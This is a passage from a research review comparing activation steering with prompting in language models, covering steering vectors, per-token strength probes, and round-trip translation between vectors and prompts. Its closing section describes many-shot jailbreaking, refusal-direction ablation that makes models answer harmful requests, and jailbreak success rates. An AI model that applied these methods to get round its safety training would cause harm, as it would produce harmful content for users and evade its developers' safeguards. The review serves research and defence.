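The percentages are relative to the effect of copying in the last token's activations from the run with correct examples, at the chosen layer and all later ones. In these two cases, effective steering moved the activation much further than the better prompt did. But copying in the activation from the run with correct examples at the chosen layer alone had almost no effect. The examples evidently influence the answer through other layers or tokens too, and a vector added at one point may have to be very large to make up for those missing changes. The ratios also compare two prompts that differ only in how they pair the answers with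 the questions, so they don't show how close the steered activation was to the nearest activation that any prompt could produce.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) suggests that distance from natural activations can matter for behaviour. The tasks included questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's activations produced a smooth path from one answer to the next, while steering in a straight line gave outputs far from that path. Points between two days on the fitted curve presumably don't match the activations from any prompt either, so testing for an exact match would not distinguish the two methods.

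A fair baseline would be the distance between the activations produced by different prompts that have the same effect. Researchers could write many instructions and sets of examples that produce one behaviour, then record the activations of the same user question after each, at the same layer. They would compare the typical distance between these activations with the distance from the steered activations to the closest of them. If the prompted activations are usually 4 apart and the steered activations are 5 from the closest, steering has reached an ordinary state for that behaviour. If a thorough search finds no prompt closer than 50, the result supports Mishra and colleagues' view without relying on exact equality.

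The comparison between steered and prompted activations should include only prompts that produce the behaviour. Otherwise the unsteered prompt may come out closest, since its activation at the first edited position is only the added vector's length away from the steered one. The smallest distances that Nikolaou and colleagues report are also a poor baseline, because they come from the closest pairs among billions of unrelated texts. Researchers would also need to swap the steered and prompted activations and measure how much the outputs change, since distance alone counts differences that have no effect on the output.

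## Whether one constant vector can imitate a prompt

Most activation steering adds the same vector at every token of a response. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the changes a prompt causes in a model's activations vary in size from token to token, so a constant vector can't reproduce them exactly. Their attempts to imitate prompts suggest that these changes don't always point in the same direction either.

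### Where in a response a prompt acts

Heyman and Vandeputte instructed Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, that is, to tell users what they want to hear, and measured the shift at each token in layer 16. In one example, a user complained that traditional holidays had become too commercial, and the model replied that it wholeheartedly agreed. The shift was consistently large at the ends of sentences and at points where the response could become more or less sycophantic, but close to zero at other tokens. Other traits and models showed similar variation.

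The pattern makes sense because an instruction to flatter the user can change the answer after the word "I", where a model might continue with "agree" or "doubt", but can hardly change anything halfway through the word "commercialised".

But a constant vector can also affect the text unevenly, because the same change in log-odds changes a word's probability more when the word was about as likely as not than when it was almost certain. The uneven shifts therefore show that constant steering and prompting differ in internal state, but outputs must be compared to tell whether they also differ in behaviour.

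The shift also builds up unevenly across layers. Layers where the prompt affects many tokens alternate with layers where it contributes almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the user's question. Earlier researchers had found the best layer for steering these traits by trial and error. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, that layer was either the last one with a large contribution from the prompt or the one right after it. The accumulated shift starts to level off at about the same depth. A vector added there can imitate most of the prompt's effect up to that point.

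### A probe that sets the strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte then built a "prompt steering replacement" model, which keeps a single direction per layer but varies the strength. It changes each activation h to

h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

Here z is the steering vector and α is an overall strength that the experimenter sets. The function λ is a small probe that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a constant b and replaces negative totals with zero.

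For example, let w = (1, 0), b = −1, z = (0, 2) and α = 1. A token with the activation (3, 1) gets λ = 2, so the model adds (0, 4). For a token with the activation (0.5, 1), the total is −0.5, so λ is zero and the activation doesn't change.

The design is inspired by attention. How much a prompt affects a token depends on the token's query, which is computed from that token's activation. The activation should therefore contain the information needed to predict the size of the shift, and w acts somewhat like a fixed key.

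Training starts with pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without. The language model writes responses to the prompts with the instruction, and judges discard responses that are incoherent or don't show the trait, so the replacement is trained only on successful prompting. The researchers then run the model on the same responses without the instruction but with the replacement in place. They adjust z, w and b to minimise the mean squared difference from the prompted activations, at the steered layer and all later ones. They also tried maximising the probability of the response text instead of matching activations.

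One version of the replacement steers a single layer, and another steers every layer, with a separate z, w and b for each. The researchers trained constant vectors with the same objectives, so a comparison can separate the benefit of training from the benefit of varying the strength.

### Scores against constant steering and prompting

The first test used three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Strong steering makes text less coherent, so the researchers compared the methods at the strength where each produced text as coherent as prompting did. The table shows how strongly the traits appeared, on a scale from 0 to 100. All the trained methods in the table learned from the prompted activations.

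| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength helped when steering a single layer, but steering every layer helped more, and varying the strength then made little difference. For these traits, constant vectors can therefore match a prompt's effect on behaviour if each layer has its own trained vector. The usual method falls short mainly because it uses one untrained vector at one layer.

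AxBench is a broader benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers. The score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of ratings for fluency, relevance to the user's request and presence of the concept. Across 500 concepts, steering every layer with varying strength scored 0.871 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Constant vectors at every layer scored 0.783 and 1.053, and a difference of means at one layer scored only 0.178 and 0.322. Steering with varying strength beat prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but its answers were less relevant, rated 1.43 against 1.76 for prompting in the smaller model and 1.74 against 1.86 in the larger one.

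Prompting did best on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows formatting rules such as avoiding commas or writing in lower case. The table shows the percentage of responses that followed the rule. All the vectors in the table come from the objective based on the response text, which mostly worked better on this test.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
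| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Varying strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A constant vector at one layer had almost no effect in three of the four models, while varying its strength raised accuracy above 50%. The researchers fixed α at 1 here without tuning it, which may have hurt some methods more than others. Prompting still beat every form of steering in Phi-3-mini and, by a wide margin, in Gemma-2-9B.

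Part of the gap between steering and prompting comes from rules with a detail to fill in, such as the number of sections. One vector for "use several sections" can't specify whether the user wants two or three. When those rules were excluded, varying the steering strength at every layer did better than prompting in three models, but in Gemma-2-9B it scored 78.1% and prompting scored 85.4%.

The other problem is that, for several types of rule, training hardly brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that the prompt's shifts don't lie along one direction. Training on the response text avoids this problem because it rewards the right output, whatever activations produce it. For these rules, steering can therefore produce nearly the same behaviour as a prompt, even though the activations remain quite different.

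Adding single-layer steering of varying strength to the written instruction raised accuracy to between 83.2% and 93.1%, but lowered coherence in all four models (only slightly in Gemma-2-9B). Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the steering strengthened the effect the instruction already had or added something the instruction lacked.

### How close the steered activations come

Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the activations directly. They measured the distance between the shift caused by steering and the shift caused by the prompt, then divided it by the size of the prompt's shift. A result of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means the steered activations are as far from the prompted ones as the unsteered activations are.

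Steering at a single layer gave an error above 1 at that layer, meaning that the steered activations were further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. The error fell below 1 in later layers. By layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B, the effect of a constant vector added at layer 16 had started to vary between tokens in much the same way as the prompt's effect, evidently because of the layers in between. Adding constant vectors at every layer gave a low error, even though each vector was the same for every token.

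As a baseline, the researchers measured the error between different instructions that ask for the same trait. From layer 10 onwards, varying the steering strength at every layer matched the prompted activations with less error than this baseline. By this measure, steering can come closer to a prompted state than another prompt for the same trait does, even if Mishra and colleagues are right that it almost never reaches that state exactly.

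Averaging probably explains some of this result. The replacement model learned from five instructions per trait, so it should produce something like the average of their shifts, which tends to be closer to each shift than the shifts are to one another. If two instructions cause shifts of 4 and 6, their average is 1 away from each, while the two shifts are 2 apart. The comparison also used text written by the prompted model. A steered model writing its own text might drift further from the prompted model's behavior.

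Vectors can produce activations that match the prompted ones without showing how the prompt works. The constant and varying versions learned quite different vectors, even in layers where both produced activations close to the prompted ones, so at most one version can be producing them the way the prompt does.

### Steering one token, five tokens or the whole response

Prompting also differs from constant steering in that an instruction enters the context once, before the response begins, whereas steering continues for as long as the model writes. Zhu and Zhu tested whether steering needs to last that long. Starting at the final prompt token, they steered that token alone, five tokens, or the entire response.

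The experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 14 billion weights, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively and writing politely. The other two were solving a maths problem and giving the final answer either in a box or in plain text. A judge model scored control, meaning how often the response showed the desired behaviour. Capability was accuracy on the maths problems for the two formatting tasks, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, for the other three.

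Each steering vector was a difference of means. The researchers either added the vector to the activation or rotated the activation, without changing its length, to a chosen angle from the vector. They used 50 tuning examples to pick the layer and strength that gave the best control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability.

Across the models and tasks, steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more capability. Steering one token usually reduced accuracy the least. Steering five gave stronger control than steering one, though full steering gave the strongest control in some cases.

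Prompting worked well for positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering controlled refusals and plain-text answers more strongly. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers. A prompt for plain text would then have to override that tendency, whereas a prompt for a box would agree with it. But each prompt was a fixed instruction of one or two sentences, while steering used a tuned layer and strength, so better prompts might narrow the gap.

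The comparison with full steering is also limited because the researchers tried only four strengths for added vectors, each ten times the last. If the best strength for full steering lies between two of these, a finer search would make full steering look less damaging. They also tried gentler schedules on OLMo 3 7B, including strengths that declined over the response or adapted to each token. Some gave more control than steering a short span, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

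Steering fewer tokens generally requires a higher strength, and Zhu and Zhu derive how much higher for a single attention head. Suppose a later token attends equally to four tokens, each steered at strength 0.5. Steering just one of the four at strength 2 has the same effect on the head's output, if the attention weights don't change. The required strength is the original strength times the total attention on all the steered tokens, divided by the attention on the one that remains. Zhu and Zhu tried several strengths for steering one token and compared the results with steering 128 tokens at strength 0.1. The predicted strength gave the smallest average difference in attention output. A different strength may work better in practice, because exactly imitating full steering might also reproduce the damage it does.

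These results can be consistent with the finding that prompts shift activations throughout a response. Later tokens can attend to an edited token as they would to an instruction, and its influence on them may range from large to none. A single edit could therefore produce uneven shifts much like a prompt's, whereas constant steering shifts every token regardless of its query. Measuring the shifts that one edited token causes in the rest of the response would test this.

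### Why the effect lasts

In the maths tasks, the format still followed the steering even though the model could write thousands of tokens between the edit and the final answer. Zhu and Zhu offer two possible explanations, which their experiments don't distinguish. The edit may create a lasting internal state, perhaps like the belief in Bigelow and colleagues' account. Or it may change the first words of the response, which then act as context for the rest.

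An experiment could separate them by combining the text of one run with the activations of another. The researchers would take the same maths problem with and without steering at the final prompt token, and stop both runs before the final answer. They would then continue from four histories:

| | Text from the steered run | Text from the unsteered run |
|---|---|---|
| Edit in place | Both possible causes | Internal state only |
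| No edit | Text only | Neither |

In the bottom-left case, the model reads the steered run's text from scratch, with no edit to its activations. In the top-right case, it reads the unsteered run's text while the edit remains at the final prompt token. The text carries the effect if the requested format mostly survives in the bottom-left case, and an internal state does if the format survives in the top-right case. Both could contribute, and their balance could differ by task. A refusal that begins with "Sorry" would probably continue without any lasting state, while the reasoning in a maths problem may contain few clues to the format of the answer. The researchers would need to exclude runs whose reasoning already contains boxes.

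To locate the state, researchers could also block later tokens from attending to the edited token partway through the response. If the response still followed the steered format, the information must have spread to other activations by then.

### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Zhu and Zhu reused existing vectors, whereas Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors to act on only a few tokens of the user's prompt, learning direction and strength together. In a search over ten AxBench concepts per model, steering the first two and last two tokens worked best. It scored 0.70 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.92 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.16 in Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.65, 0.86 and 0.93 for vectors trained to act on every token of the prompt and response. Steering the whole prompt expressed the concepts most strongly but gave worse answers overall.

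In a larger test, with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen, the best four-token vectors scored 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102 in the three models, while prompting scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060. Prompting scored clearly higher than the vectors in Gemma-2-9B and lower in the other two models.

Bao and colleagues also had models solve arithmetic word problems while expressing an unrelated concept. These are the percentages of correct answers, with vectors trained to make responses containing the concept more probable:

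| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Vector on every token | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Restricting the vector to four tokens prevented most of the damage, though a written instruction did even less damage. The prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and the four-token vectors had lower overall steering scores than the vectors that acted everywhere in the two Gemma models (0.36 against 0.66, and 0.49 against 0.64), but a higher score in Qwen2.5-32B (1.04 against 0.75). Prompting scored higher than both kinds of vector in all three models, even though an instruction also acts from only a few positions.

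Continuous steering had an advantage when the user's message told the model to avoid the concept. This instruction weakened the effect of prompting the most. Among the steering methods, it weakened full-strength vectors on every token the least. Evidently, a second instruction in the context can counteract the first more easily than a vector applied at every token.

According to Bao and colleagues, vectors made for continuous steering can't simply be applied to a few prompt tokens instead, because the best directions for the two methods differ. This seems to conflict with Zhu and Zhu's success in reusing vectors, but the difference may come from the tasks. A model can already refuse or be polite, so brief steering may be enough to trigger that behavior, while an arbitrary concept has to keep reappearing in an otherwise unrelated answer.

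### Side effects on other abilities

AxBench scores cover only the concept, fluency and relevance. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among others. They compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including the replacement models of Heyman and Vandeputte, and averaged the losses on eleven measures to get a single side-effect score.

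No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. The replacement model that steers every layer beat prompting on AxBench's own score, but lost this clear advantage once the wider tests counted. Results for 50 concepts in Gemma-2-2B show the trade-off. Each column is a change on a scale from 0 to 2, relative to the unsteered model:

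| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Varying strength, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The quality of the prompt matters, since the fixed template had a weaker effect than the tailored prompts and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. Steering reached a stronger effect than either prompt, so it is still useful for someone who wants more of the concept and accepts the loss of relevance. The difference of means did poorly on both effect and relevance. That may be partly because Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, whereas Bao and colleagues chose layer 10 for the same model, reasoning that middle layers usually work best.

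When requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the tailored prompts kept all of their overall improvement, the replacement model at every layer kept 92%, and the difference of means kept 46%. The concepts usually carried over to the new languages, but most methods reduced relevance and fluency more than they had in English.

Some side effects seem to reflect links between behaviours rather than general damage. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated measures, and that reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. Similarity between vectors' directions does not predict their side effects well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found that this similarity explained at most 23% of the coupling. The paper's forecasting method was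 better at ranking the side effects and predicting their sign before any steering.

Steering only selected tokens can also harm a model's general abilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that steers only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary. Llama-3.3-70B kept most of its abilities when the method was used to make it more compassionate. But when the researchers steered for honesty, even neutral tokens fell on the wrong side, so the method also steered harmless inputs, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by 16 points. A rule for varying the strength should therefore be tested on inputs that need no steering.

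## Translating prompts into vectors and vectors into prompts

If a prompt and a steering vector do the same thing, it should be possible to convert either into the other. Researchers routinely convert prompts into vectors, since every difference-of-means vector is computed from activations on some set of prompts. Converting a vector into a prompt requires a search through possible texts. If the translation is good, converting a vector into text and back should also produce a vector that points in the same direction, or at least has the same effect.

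### Seven prompts for the same behaviour

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors from seven types of prompt on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It used 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as accepting changes to one's goals. Each prompt type included one or more of three ingredients: an instruction for or against the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in after the question. A question with none of these offers no contrast between the behaviour and its opposite.

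For each type, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 13 from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On average across the datasets, all seven vectors made the desired answer more likely, and none was clearly better than the rest. But the cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

This is partly because the researchers read the activations at different positions. When the prompt included a filled-in answer, they read them at the answer, where the model is already predicting what follows it; otherwise, they read them at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Sampling noise doesn't explain the result, because vectors from different samples of the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99 once the samples had a few hundred questions.

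But position is only part of the explanation. Three of the types (instruction, examples, or both) had no filled-in answer, so the researchers read all three at the same point, but the cosines between them were only 0.32 to 0.44. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that instructions and examples rely on mostly different attention heads.

### What a cosine of 0.07 means

A cosine of 0.07 corresponds to an angle of 86 degrees, nearly a right angle. Each activation in this model is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and two random vectors of that length usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. So 0.07 is a little more than chance would give, but the true chance level is hard to state because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

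The low cosine shows that neither vector is a rescaled copy of the other. If only the first vector's direction affected the answer, the second would have to be about 14 times as long to have the same effect.

Low cosine similarity does not show that the vectors have nothing important in common. As Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, vectors can differ a lot in parts that don't affect the output. For example, if the log-odds of an answer equal the first number in an activation, adding either (0.73, 0.68) or (0.73, −0.68) raises them by 0.73, although the cosine between the two vectors is 0.07. The second number may come from an incidental difference between the prompts. One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's prompt pairs for formality contrasts drafting a professional email with texting a friend, so the vector may encode the medium as well as the tone.

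On other questions the second number may matter, and the two vectors would then have different effects. Braun (2025) looked for such differences among the same seven prompt types in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Across datasets, the effects of the different vectors were highly correlated, often above 0.8, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with the others. Across individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, even though the vectors had similar average effects. The vector from five examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to work better on questions where those vectors worked worse.

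The thesis also gives a reason not to trust a vector just because it is stable. When the prompts had an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full data, but these vectors steered no better than the rest. They may be stable partly because the instruction's wording affects every pair in the same way. If so, averaging over more questions can't remove that effect.

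### Reading activations before or after the behaviour

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, studied the choice of source activations in free text, using Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They had 20 targets, which included mentioning coffee, writing with many emojis and giving nonsensical answers. For the emoji target, the source text was either an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, the same prompt with an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. The researchers then read the last token's activation or averaged over all tokens. A response counted as a success if a judge model found it readable and found the target in it. These are averages over the three models:

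| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Text that only displays the behaviour gave the weakest vectors. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do, and that activations recorded after the behaviour has appeared are less useful. Averaging over prompt and answer still worked fairly well (in Qwen it slightly beat the prompt alone), which they explain by noting that the middle of an emoji-filled answer also comes before more emojis. All the rates come from the best layer and strength found in a search, so they would probably be lower with settings fixed in advance. When the researchers chose the settings on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still gave better vectors than the averaged answer.

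They then compared vectors made from an instruction, from three examples, and from both together. Each source text stopped just before the target, as in "Before bed, I like to settle down with my" for the target "dog". Combining the instruction and the examples gave the best vectors in all three models. The instruction alone was competitive, but the examples alone did less well. On 16 tasks such as giving antonyms, all three sources worked far better than text that already contained the answer.

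Ye and colleagues got a further improvement by changing what they subtracted. An activation just before "dog" also reflects the question and the unfinished sentence. They therefore recorded the same token again with only the final question and the unfinished sentence in the context, and subtracted that. The result is the prompt-induced shift at that token. The table gives success rates for vectors that average over many such prompts:

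| What the researchers subtracted | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% | 16.8% | 40.6% |
| Activations on contrasting prompts | 60.1% | 34.8% | 58.4% |
| Activations on the same text without the added prompt | 86.3% | 54.6% | 72.5% |

This is good evidence that a prompt can be translated into a vector. The average shift in activations that a prompt causes just before the behaviour often produces that behaviour on new questions when added as a constant vector. But the table compares vectors only with each other, so the 86.3% doesn't measure how much of the prompt's own effect the vector keeps.

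They also tested whether the part that two vectors share affects behaviour, which cosine similarity doesn't measure. They took vectors averaged over prompt and answer and removed the component along a direction computed from activations before the behaviour. Success fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma, from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama and from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen. The shared part therefore affects behaviour, but more than half of the success remained without it in each model.

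The source made a large difference here but little in the study by Braun and colleagues. This may be because the studies used different measures. A small push can change the preference between two given answers, while free text counts as a success only if the behaviour appears. Braun's group also always subtracted activations for the opposite behaviour, while some of the vectors in Ye's first comparison came from positive examples alone and so kept more of the irrelevant content.

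### Vectors computed over many examples

If examples and steering push an activation in the same direction, a vector computed from a long prompt should point the same way as one computed from a single question. Bigelow and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with their psychopathy questions. They usually computed the vector from a question followed by "Yes" or "No", but here they put up to 128 examples before the question.

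Adding the first example made the vector much longer and sharply reduced its cosine similarity with the zero-shot vector. With more examples, the vector grew slowly in most layers. When all the vectors were rescaled to the zero-shot vector's length, those computed with examples steered less than the zero-shot vector. Their effect recovered slightly as the number of examples increased, but stayed weaker.

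Rescaling could produce this result, which Bigelow and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Suppose only the first number in a vector affects the persona. The zero-shot vector is (3, 0), and the many-shot vector is (4, 8), with a length of about 8.9. Shrinking the many-shot vector to the zero-shot vector's length of 3 gives about (1.3, 2.7). It now steers less than half as strongly as the zero-shot vector, although its first number was larger before rescaling. If this explanation is right, the examples push the activations towards the persona but also change many other things.

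It is unclear what those other things are. For instance, if the same examples come before both answers, an answer that doesn't fit the persona is unexpected after 128 that do, and the vector may partly encode that surprise. Bigelow and colleagues present the experiment as exploratory, and it covers only one model and one persona. It is still evidence against the simplest geometric picture behind their belief account, in which examples and steering move activations along a single line, but their formula for behaviour doesn't depend on that picture.

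### Searching for text that matches a vector

Zhu and Zhu started from a prompt and solved for a vector that matched its effect on attention. Akar (2026) did the reverse in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, by searching for text whose activations match steered ones. Mishra and colleagues' theorems imply that an exact match almost surely doesn't exist, so the goal is to find text that matches as closely as possible.

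The main test case was answering English questions in German. Akar built a difference-of-means vector from German questions with German answers and their English counterparts. He added it at four layers, but only at the fixed tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the reply. He then searched for 20 tokens to put after the user's question that would bring the activations at those fixed tokens as close as possible to the steered ones. A reply counted only if a language detector classified it as German and it wasn't repetitive.

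Each of 30 questions had its own text, matched to steering at strength 2. With these texts, Gemma-2-2B replied in German to 26 questions, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B to 29 each, and Llama-3.2-3B to all 30. Adding the vector directly at the same tokens made Gemma reply in German to 27 questions, so in that model the texts worked almost as well as the vector.

For refusal, the other behaviour in the thesis, the match was weaker.

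A separate text for each question might depend on details of that question, so Akar also searched for one text that works for many. He fitted it to 20 questions, tried it on 30 new ones, and then gave it to other models along with the original 20 questions:

| Model used in the search | 20 fitted questions | 30 new questions | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0% | 73.3% | Gemma-1.1-2B 65.0%, Gemma-2-9B 5.0% |
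| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.0% | 80.0% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 95.0%, Qwen3-4B 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0% | 96.7% | Llama-3.2-1B 95.0% |

The texts mostly made no sense to a human reader, so Akar tried versions made readable with a larger model's help. The readable version for Gemma-2-2B worked on 96.7% of the new questions in that model and on all 30 in Gemma-2-9B, where the earlier text had almost always failed. It produced activations about as far from the steered ones as the earlier text had, so a closer match can't explain the improvement. A readable text may simply work as a request for German, which other models can follow too. Success in another model is weak evidence about the vector anyway, because the search never used that model's activations.

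At steering strength 1, the search over real text succeeded on 53.3% of questions in Gemma-2-2B and 80.0% in Qwen3-1.7B. When Akar allowed input vectors that needn't correspond to any token, the rates rose to 96.7% and 93.3%. Replacing each of these vectors with the nearest real token then gave no German replies. These results are what one would expect if prompts are scattered points in a continuous space and the useful inputs often lie between them.

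Akar also tried putting the text before the question in Gemma-2-2B. Text placed there can affect the question's tokens, so he could try to match activations at those tokens too. At strength 2, the text worked on 60.0% of questions when matched only at the fixed tokens, and on 33.3% when matched at the question's tokens as well. The good results for German therefore come from matching activations at a few positions, and they don't show that a text can imitate steering across a whole conversation.

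### From the matching text back to a vector

To complete the round trip, Akar took the 30 texts found for Gemma-2-2B and measured the shift that each caused at the fixed tokens. He then removed the texts and used these shifts as steering vectors, either giving each question the shift from its own text or adding the average shift to every question:

| Strength | Average shift | Each question's own shift |
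|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 63.3% |

The behaviour mostly carried over in translation. Since the texts imitated steering at strength 2, a perfect copy of the vector would reach the original 90% at strength 1. The average shift reached only 66.7% at that strength, and doubling the strength made up part of the difference.

A question's own shift worked less well than the average shift, probably because each text causes some changes that have nothing to do with German, and averaging over 30 texts cancels many of them. The average shift therefore combines 30 translations, so the result for single texts better measures what one translation preserves. In Gemma, the texts themselves worked on 86.7% of questions, but the questions' own shifts at strength 1 worked on only 50.0%.

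This loss may be partly because the reply's tokens can no longer attend to the text itself. Adding the shifts at four layers may also count the effects of earlier layers more than once.

### What a convincing round trip would need

Akar measured whether the recovered vector produces German, but a vector could do that and still point in a very different direction from the original. A stricter test would report the cosine between the two, with both read at the same layer and tokens. The results for the seven prompt types provide a scale for judging that cosine. Vectors from two samples of the same prompts had a cosine above 0.99. Vectors from different types of prompt for the same behaviour had cosines of 0.32 to 0.44 when the researchers read the activations just before the answer, and 0.25 to 0.86 when they read them at a filled-in answer, with the highest values for very similar prompts.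 A recovered vector with a cosine of 0.8 would therefore be about as close to the original as vectors from very similar prompts are to each other. If the cosine were 0.1, the conversion would have preserved the behaviour but not the vector. Steering separately with the part the two vectors share and with the remainder, much as Ye's group did, would show which produces the German.

The search also needs controls. One is to run it on a random vector of the same length. If it finds text whose activations are just as close to those the random vector produces, we can learn little about German from closeness alone. Another control is the plain instruction "Please answer in German". Akar started the search from this instruction, which made essentially no difference to the success rate. It would be more informative to leave the instruction unchanged and measure how far its activations are from the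 steered ones. If the instruction works as well as the text found by the search but its activations are much further away, then prompting and steering reach the same behaviour through different states.

Behaviours that are hard to put into words would make a harder test than German, which takes only four words to request. The test also needs more questions. With 30 questions, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%, so the difference between the recovered vector and the original could be chance. The researchers should also compare the effects question by question, because vectors with similar average effects can work on different questions.

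Finally, the test should start from a prompt as well as from a vector, and it should repeat the round trip more than once. If the translation is faithful, the cosine with the original vector will stay close to 1. If each round trip instead produced a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to the previous one, and the errors were unrelated, the cosine with the original would fall to about 0.51 after three trips.

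## Many-shot jailbreaks and refusal steering compared

Akar found texts that imitated steering towards German well, but the match was weaker for refusal. The comparison matters most in practice for refusal. Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests, and both steering vectors and prompts known as jailbreaks can undo that training. If the two work through the same mechanism inside the model, tests with one would help developers predict the effect of the other.

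### Two findings from 2024

In 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, in which showing a model many examples of an assistant answering harmful requests makes it more likely to answer another. The effect follows a power law in the number of examples, and Bigelow and colleagues built this power law into their formula for evidence. With an exponent of 0.5, each fourfold increase in examples, such as from 4 to 16 or from 16 to 64, halves the part of the model's prediction error that examples can remove.

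In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. Chat models refused even harmless requests when this vector was added at every token, and they answered harmful requests when the direction was removed from their activations.

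Newer work suggests that steering refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different sets of prompts and argues that a single direction doesn't capture refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) argues that chain of thought, the reasoning many recent models write before they answer, disrupts simple steering of refusal.

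For many-shot jailbreaking, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, give success rates on two standard sets of harmful requests:

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 10.2% |

The paper labels these as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere it gives 63.5% as Llama's peak at 64 examples and 39.5% as the top of Qwen's range between 32 and 256, so the exact number of examples is uncertain. Two other large models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, reached 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 examples. Models with low rates may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. An attack spread over several turns of conversation succeeded on every AdvBench request with GPT-4o. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and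 the rates may not hold for newer ones.

### Vectors taken from jailbreaks

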